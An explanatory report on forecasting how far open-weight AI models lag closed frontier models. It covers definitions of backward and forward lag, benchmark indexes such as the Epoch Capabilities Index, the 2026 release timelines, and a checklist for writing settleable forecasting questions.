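# Forecasting the capability gap between open-weight and closed frontier AI models

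## What open-weight and closed models are, and why the gap between them is forecast

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets other people use the model only through its own service or a partner's. The most capable models have been closed, and open-weight developers have tended to reach the same level some months later. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports an average delay of four months on general tests since January 2026 and six to seven months on cybersecurity tests. Forecasting the gap means estimating how long that delay will be at a later date and how certain the estimate is.

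The delay matters because a company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, refuse some requests and withdraw the model, while nobody can do this with an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters.

### Weights, and what downloading them allows

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the function again, building up an answer one token at a time. A developer's computers set the weights during training, after which the weights stay fixed and are stored in ordinary files. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that this model,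 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read all the probabilities. The paper defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may include several models, with further steps before and after them. A closed model's test score therefore applies to whatever the company was running behind its interface that day, rather than to one known set of weights, as an open-weight model's score does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source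 AI* (2026) notes that the scores for two leading closed models of that summer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, come from deployed systems with fallbacks, meaning that another model may answer some of the requests.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline on their own machines, without sending confidential data to anyone else. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, such as text in a minority language or from a specialised trade. Researchers can inspect the weights directly, which some work on how models function internally requires. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that the developer can no longer see who uses the model or trace abuse back to its source. Nor can it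 update the copies people already have. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered version. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some are too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Its files take up 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to 问舟's report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Even the compressed files are far too large for a home graphics card. The model has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only about 104 billion of the weights in each step of the computation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but the operator still has to store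 all of them. Smaller models need far less memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on devices with 16 gigabytes, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025).

Many people therefore rent open-weight models too. Willison found nine hosting companies selling GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, almost all at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $5 and $30 for its closed GPT-5.5. Customers of an open-weight model can also switch hosts or buy hardware to run the model themselves, and no single company can take it off the market.

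### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", a term from software with a stricter meaning. Nathan Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguished the two terms. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run its trained weights, and it is open source if its training data and code are also released. Someone with only the weights can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. The models that do meet the stricter standard come largely from research groups, such as EleutherAI with Pythia and Ai2 with OLMo. Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data used to train its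 Nemotron models.

Open-weight models have different licences. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the notice. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, and Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Lambert does not count such licences as open source, and adds that courts have tested few of these terms. The terms matter a lot to companies' lawyers but do little to slow the spread of a capability, because a licence is unlikely to stop someone who means to misuse a model. A forecast of the gap therefore separates open from closed models by whether their weights are available, whatever the licence.

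### Training runs, compute, distillation and benchmarks

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's weights in small steps so that its outputs improve by some measure. The first run usually teaches the model to predict text. Later runs, called post-training, shape it for particular work, often by reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards outputs that earned a reward. Post-training can improve a model considerably. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 44 to 55 in the roughly three months between the two models.

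Compute is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, used to train, test or run models. It costs money and requires scarce chips, which is one reason some developers cannot immediately follow the leaders. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Paying customers can collect a closed model's outputs, so keeping its weights secret is not enough to prevent distillation.

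A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. It is public if anyone can download the tasks and private if the owner withholds them. Nearly every estimate of the gap relies on a single benchmark or a combination of several.

### The leading open-weight releases

The months up to August 2026 come from Lambert's timeline, and the exact days for the later models come from news reports and the developers' pages. From GLM-5.2 onwards, the table lists separately the day a developer first announced or offered a model and the day it published the weights.

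| Model | Developer | Announced or first offered | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta (US) | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
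| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

Meta led for the first two years. It presented Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters, as the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. DeepSeek then released DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it with Alibaba's Qwen models as Chinese releases that performed comparably to the leading closed models. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

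Releases in 2026 came faster and were larger. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index when the next-best open-weight model scored 44. A month later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Axios described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, eleven days after the announcement.

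GLM-5.3 is the exception in the table because Z.ai deliberately delayed releasing its weights. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, the company said the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and that it wanted to harden the model first. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The weights were public two weeks after the announcement.

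Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is the first open-weight model that the company developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The United States again has a strong open-weight model, though not clearly the strongest. In Amazon's (2026) comparison on twelve benchmarks, Ergo has the best open-weight score on Amazon's three internal benchmarks and one of the nine public ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best on the other eight.

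Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Of the ten releases on Lambert's timeline between January 2025 and August 2026, all but gpt-oss are Chinese, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, probably the more price-conscious part, so this is better evidence of what developers who shop around use than of what large firms with contracts use. Companies outside China that publish weights include Meta, Google, Nvidia and the French company Mistral.

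The leading closed models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it is newer than the GPT-6 Astra in Amazon's comparison. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2. The closed models' lead depends heavily on the test. In Amazon's own runs on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks at the first attempt, slightly more than Fable 5.2's 75.2%. On Terminal-Bench Science, which sets scientific computing tasks, the figures were 35.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 70.2% for Fable 5.2.

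### Who needs the forecast

Forecasts are needed because most decisions about AI concern future models, and a measured lag describes only existing ones. It is also unclear whether the lag will grow or shrink. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) repeats an earlier theoretical argument by the same authors that it could shrink on a measure with a ceiling, such as the share of test questions answered correctly. On such a measure, a developer with a constant compute budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing, because both end up near the maximum score. The argument depends on the ceiling, and on a measure without one the leader may keep or extend its lead.

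Several groups have to plan around a guess about the lag, and they would plan differently for three months than for twelve. For defenders, the people who protect software and networks from attack, a new closed model gives advance notice of what attackers will later be able to do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If the lag is three months, defenders have that long to find and fix weaknesses with the closed model before attackers have an unmonitored equivalent, so they would pay for early access and automate their updates. If it is twelve, an annual round of upgrades might be enough. The lag only helps if defenders use it, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the time between two releases from the defences actually deployed in that time.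 Regulators facing a three-month lag would have to prepare in advance, because they could not wait to see harm from a closed model and still write a rule in time for the open-weight version. A year would let them study the closed model in use first. A closed developer with a year's lead can charge high prices for long enough to recover much of the cost of a training run. With a three-month lead, it would have to earn more from other advantages, such as distribution and customer relationships, two of the defences against competitors that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions. Open-weight developers would want to do more of their own testing if the lag were three months, since the world would have had little time to discover what a capability does before they made it permanently available. Buyers who expected a three-month lag would sign short contracts,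 keep their systems easy to switch and wait for the open-weight equivalent, while those who expected twelve would pay for the closed model wherever the work needed it. Open-weight models can save buyers a lot of money. One developer's estimate, cited in the same paper on financial markets, is about $10 for an hour of assisted coding on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

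## Stating exactly which gap is being forecast

People use "the gap" for several quantities that do not always change together. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading models as of 3 December 2026 on a single index. Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The gap was therefore 31 points, three months or six months, depending on the measure and on which open-weight models were counted, and a forecaster has to choose one definition before anyone can check the forecast.

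### Backward lag and forward lag

Let C(t) be the highest score that any closed model has reached by date t, and O(t) the highest that any open-weight model has reached. The score gap is C(t) − O(t). It is easy to compute, but a point doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Ergo trailed Fable 5.2 by 45 points, about 1.5 times Kimi K3.1 Pro's 31, but Ergo's delay was nearly twice as long as Kimi's.

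Most decisions depend on time, which gives two further quantities:

Backward lag = t − (the first date on which C reached O(t))

Forward lag = (the first date on which O reaches C(t)) − t

The backward lag is how long ago the best closed model was as capable as the best open-weight model is now. Anyone can calculate it today because both dates are in the past. The forward lag is how long it will take for an open-weight model to match today's best closed one. It depends on models that nobody has released, so for the current frontier it is always a forecast. People who quote a gap usually mean the backward lag, but a defender who has just seen a new closed model needs to know the forward lag.

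Once an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, the forward lag and the backward lag are the same interval, assigned to different dates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which matched it on several tests on 20 January 2025. The 4.3 months between those dates are the forward lag for September 2024 and the backward lag for January 2025.

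Simple formulas follow if both records rise in straight lines, the closed one by g_c points a year and the open-weight one by g_o. To find when the closed frontier stood at the open-weight level, one moves back down the closed line, which drops g_c points for each year. To find when open-weight models will reach the closed level, one moves up the open-weight line, which climbs g_o points a year. So:

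Backward lag = (C − O) / g_c

Forward lag = (C − O) / g_o

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 160, the best open-weight model scores 150, and the closed record rises by 20 points a year. The backward lag is 10/20 of a year, or six months. It doesn't depend on how fast the open-weight record is rising, but the forward lag does.

| Open-weight record rises by | Backward lag now | Forward lag now | Backward lag in a year |
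|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 6 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 20 points a year | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 25 points a year | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months |

The two lags agree only in the middle row. Telling defenders that they have six months to prepare because the measured lag is six months assumes that both records rise at the same speed. The two lags can differ by more in published estimates than they do in the table. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines that put Kimi K3 about six months behind in July 2026, but projected that the first Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would come 11 months after it.

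In real records, the rate of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If a frontier speeds up from 15 to 28.5 points a year, a constant 10-point gap shrinks from eight months to just over four. The slope in the backward formula therefore has to be measured over the part of the closed record between the two levels. The slope in the forward formula is the future growth rate of open-weight models, which is much harder to estimate.

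Dividing by the frontier's rate of progress also turns errors in the scores into errors in the lag. scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 155.5 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, that interval spans about three and a half months of lag.

### Why the lag rises by a day each day

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the records climb in steps. An open-weight model's score usually falls between the scores of two closed models, and a forecaster has to choose which one to count from. On the ECI, Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag was 4.4 months counted from the stronger model and 5.3 months from the weaker. The definition above uses the first date on which C reached O(t), so it always counts from the stronger model and gives the shorter lag. scaling01 avoided the choice by fitting smooth lines through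 both records and got 6.1 months, but smooth lines hide sudden breaks in the trend.

Raschka's figures show the effect of the steps over time. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models released years apart. He measured the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that closed model was Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December, neither model had changed and no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93.

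After every open-weight record, the lag grows by a day with each day that passes, because O(t) and the date on which closed models first reached it stay fixed. When a better open-weight model arrives, the lag drops at once, so a plot of the lag looks like a sawtooth.

New closed models do not affect the backward lag. When Anthropic announced its new models on 9 November ("Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", November 2026), the score gap widened, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag only went from 68 days to 69, as it would have without the announcement. The forward lag, by contrast, shrinks by a day each day while the closed record stands, and jumps when a closed developer sets a new one.

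The lag can vary widely between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. If no other open-weight model passed it on this index before K3.1 Pro, the lag grew to 194 days by 3 November, then fell to 64 the next day when K3.1 Pro arrived. The average over those hundred days would be about 145. In general, if a record-setting open-weight model starts L days behind and the next one arrives D days later, the average lag over that period is roughly L + D/2.

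A single average doesn't show this variation. A four-month average could describe a lag that stays at four months or one that swings between two and six. An average of launch-day lags is also lower than an average over all days, because it samples only the low points. Raschka found several flagship models roughly two to six months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. The lag between those launches would usually have been longer.

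### Gaps that are still open

*How far behind are open models?* measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and records the time between a closed model first reaching each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. On any given day, open-weight models have yet to reach some of the thresholds that closed models have passed, so a forecaster must decide how to treat these unfinished waits.

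Leaving out closed-model records that open-weight models have not yet matched makes recent gaps look short. Suppose open-weight developers match half of all closed-model records after three months and the other half after twelve, so the true average is seven and a half months. In December, a forecaster looking at the records set since June would find that only the three-month waits had ended. Averaging only those would give a gap of three months, which would seem to have more than halved when nothing had changed.

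One remedy is to record each unfinished wait as a minimum, such as "at least five months", as medical statisticians do for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. *How far behind are open models?* instead dates each wait by when the open-weight model caught up. Only complete waits then enter the data, so present figures are comparable with past ones. The result describes the gaps that open-weight models have just closed and leaves out newer gaps that are still open.

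Recording waits this way also means that one release can contribute several. A reader of the analysis asked what would follow if DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 40% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. That score would end a wait of about five months for the level closed models reached in November 2025, and waits of eight or nine months for the lower levels of Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. Raschka's method would count only the five-month wait. Both methods are backward-looking, but they would give different averages from the same scores.

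### Which capability

The choice of test can matter more than anything above. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 objected that the 35 included no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Kimi K3 led every model, including Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, but it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

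Indexes that combine many tests also give different gaps. At its announcement on 16 July, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Raschka's 95-day lag on the Progress Index would have been 84 days, or 2.8 months, on the same date. The later K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index to Fable 5.1's 53. Its lag on the Intelligence Index would be shorter because it would be counted from Claude Opus 5.5, which came after Fable 5.1.

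Sometimes the open-weight model is ahead. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of AI agents, Amazon lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 73.3 and the best closed model in its comparison at 69.5. If no closed model has reached the open-weight score, the formula for the backward lag has no date to count from. The forecasting question then needs a rule that either sets the lag to zero or counts it as negative, starting from the open-weight release.

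### Which open-weight models, and which dates

On 3 December the gap for American open-weight models was 84 days longer than the gap for all open-weight models. A government office that may buy only American models has to plan around Ergo, while a bank worried about attackers has to plan around whichever open-weight model is strongest. Counting only Chinese open-weight models currently makes less difference. When *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with those models alone, the results were nearly the same back to July 2024, though the gap before then was notably larger. A comparison between countries measures a different gap, since it counts any closed Chinese models among the followers and any American open-weight models among the leaders.

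A forecast must also specify whether the lag ends when a model is announced or when its weights are published. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and paid service for twelve days before publishing the weights, and until then the model was closed. Its lag was 52 days to the announcement and 64 days to the weights. A business that wants cheap access can use the earlier date, but only the weights date matters to anyone concerned about people removing a model's safeguards.

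The start of the wait is harder to date, because a closed developer may have a model long before the public does. Anthropic had the first version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a limited release on 7 April to a dozen or so launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, for defensive security work, with no plan for general availability. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first model of the same class for general use, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

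Raschka counts Ergo's 177-day lag from 9 June. The table recalculates the lag from the other dates, assuming that Mythos Preview would also have reached Ergo's score. This assumption is plausible because Anthropic expected users to find the Preview's successor, Mythos 5, "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the Preview, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.

| Start of the clock | Date in 2026 | Ergo's lag on 3 December |
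|---|---|---|
| Early version in use inside Anthropic | 24 February | 282 days |
| Limited release to partners | 7 April | 240 days |
| General release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 177 days |
| Access to Fable 5 restored | 1 July | 155 days |

The first and last rows are more than four months apart. The February date comes closest to Anthropic's actual lead, but it is a poor basis for a series of measurements because the early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic tested for the system card, and other companies rarely publish such dates. scaling01 used 7 April for these reasons. April is also when defenders with access could start work. The June date suits a forecast about what ordinary customers can buy.

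Even a general release may not give the public every capability. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, so in June the public did not get the hacking ability that had kept Mythos Preview restricted. A forecasting question about that ability needs a separate date, or a rule on whether access by vetted users counts. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

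### A checklist for a question that can be settled

Two strangers could settle this question in the same way: "On 1 June 2027, how many days will have passed since a closed model on general sale first reached the score of the best open-weight model from any country, on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index?" Anyone writing a different question should specify the following.

- **Test:** Name the benchmark or index, its version and who runs it. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, so the index's name alone is not enough.
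- **Quantity:** Choose score gap, backward lag or forward lag. For a forward lag, name the closed model or the score to match, and set a deadline. If no open-weight model has matched it by then, record "longer than" the time elapsed.
- **Closed side:** Decide whether internal models, models for vetted partners and suspended models count.
- **Open-weight side:** Decide which countries count, and require that anyone can download the weights.
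- **Dates:** State whether the clock stops at the announcement or at the publication of the weights.
- **Day or average:** Give a single day, or a period and a method of averaging that includes the days between releases.
- **Matching:** Say whether a model must equal the score or come within its margin of error, and which setting to use if a model has several levels of effort.
- **Open-weight lead:** Say what to record if the open-weight model is ahead.
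- **Revisions:** Set the day on which to read the scores, since later tests can change them.

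## Measuring how far behind open-weight models have been

Estimates of the backward lag published in 2026 range from about three to ten months. Some researchers measure how much later open-weight models reached particular scores on single benchmarks than closed models did. Others combine many benchmarks into one ability score per model and compare when open-weight and closed models reached the same score, which lets them include models tested on different benchmarks. Any forecast starts from these past lags, so a forecaster needs to know how each one was estimated.

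### Timing the wait for each score

*How far behind are open models?* measures the time between a closed model passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. It comes from the team that runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unfamiliar machine-learning problems. The study uses nine public and eight private benchmarks, and most of the results come from Epoch AI's database.

DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days (4.3 months) after o1-preview. The number of data points its release adds depends on the scores. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best closed model before o1-preview scored 52% on a benchmark and the best open-weight model scored 50%. o1-preview then scored 68%, its successor o1 scored 78% on 17 December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 76%.

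| Threshold | First closed model to pass it | First open-weight model to pass it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 65% | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| 70%, 75% | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 days |

The team counts each pair of models only once per benchmark, so the five thresholds give two data points, 4.3 and 1.1 months, which average 2.7. Measured on its launch day, DeepSeek-R1 would have been only 1.1 months behind, because o1 was the first closed model to reach its score. Threshold timing therefore gives a longer lag than a launch-day measurement whenever an open-weight release overtakes several closed models at once. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has a data point of about ten months on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, although the team says the model itself was not that far behind.

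The method works only if every important model has been tested on every benchmark, which is rarely the case. For each threshold, the team used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether some untested model would probably have passed it first and changed the result much. If so, they dropped the data point. They overruled some of Claude's judgments, always to keep a point. About 110 points remained. The reasons are public, but another team could reasonably have kept a different set.

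Open-weight models lagged closed frontier models by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both lags were smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and have grown since. The private and public sets share no benchmarks, so a single unusual benchmark is unlikely to explain the growth. The lag was larger on reasoning benchmarks than on other kinds, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't show whether the difference is due to the type of task or to the benchmarks being private.

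The scores vary in quality. On six of the 17 benchmarks, one independent evaluator ran every model the same way. Four depend largely on results that developers or other outsiders submitted, and the other seven have smaller problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard expert questions, every open-weight crossing uses a score that the team added by hand from public or self-reported sources.

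Scores also vary a little from run to run, so the first model to pass a threshold often does so by luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to get an early lucky pass, which makes the lag look longer. Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, since a model is unlikely to be lucky on all of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

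Item response theory comes from exam design. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and a statistician can estimate both from a table of results. Epoch AI treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Its index, the ECI, gives model i an ability θ_i, and gives benchmark j a difficulty d_j and a slope a_j. The predicted score is:

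Score of model i on benchmark j = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j (θ_i − d_j)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the predicted score rises with ability. For example, on a benchmark of difficulty 150, an open-weight model with ability 150 has a predicted score of 50%. A closed model with ability 158 has a predicted score of 69% if the slope is 0.1 and 92% if it is 0.3. Software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

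Two models' scores can then be compared even if the models share no benchmark, as long as other models took both sets of tests. The formula uses only differences between ability and difficulty, so Epoch can choose where the scale starts and how large one point is. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI took every Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score that both open-weight and closed models had passed and measured how much later open-weight models reached it. This is threshold timing with finely spaced thresholds on one combined scale. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch's headline rounded it to three. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

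Epoch counted a model as having caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 (125 points) caught up with GPT-4 (126) after about 14 months. Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The gap on the ECI was smallest in the summer of 2024, several months before the low point in the WeirdML team's curves. Raschka's launch-day lags support Epoch's earlier date, since Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the closed frontier than DeepSeek-R1. Some of the WeirdML team's 2023 and 2024 scores are self-reported, so the exact date of the low point in their curves is one of their weaker findings.

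Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated Epoch's figure with a different kind of average, taken over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the closed record was not significantly above it. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as level with the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

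Their rule is generous to open-weight models. If the open-weight model's ECI score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so the strict rule puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind on its release day. By 28 May, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 6.3 months. If 5% of the refits had put Kimi K2.6 ahead of the GPT-5.2 models of December 2025, which scored 153.7 and 154.2, the lag would have been measured from 5 February, when stronger closed models came out, and would have been 2.4 months on release day.

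Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The lag can still be four months because the closed record rises in steps. It stayed at about 150 points from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro's in November, so the lag of an open-weight model slightly better than GPT-5 is counted from November.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the two estimates average differently and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval. The first estimate averages over scores, so a release that raises the record by ten points counts ten times as much as one that raises it by one point. The second averages over days, so a long pause between open-weight releases counts heavily. The second estimate may also be too low, because the ECI includes only models with enough public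 test results, and companies sometimes hold back their strongest models.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models have lagged behind American ones. For each day, it counted the time since the leading American model was no more than one point ahead of that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the analysis ended in mid-December 2025, the lag was eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, but their average lag was twice the 3.5 months for open-weight models in general, partly because Meta's Llama models were ahead of the Chinese ones early in the period.

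The most recent ECI gap in Mozilla's report was 5 points on 1 September 2026, five weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The gap had averaged 8 points in the spring.

### The US government's tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also measures the lag. CAISI runs the models itself, whereas Epoch mostly collects scores, some from its own runs and some from other evaluators. CAISI downloads open-weight models to its own cloud servers and checks the set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published results.

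In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a simpler version of item response theory, fitted to individual tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Without a slope, the formula treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, and the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). A given rise in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. That gain takes a model from solving a task 50% of the time to 91%, or from 10% to 53% on a harder task.

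DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of solving any one task. Differences on whole benchmarks look smaller because the average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 79% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.4 times as high.

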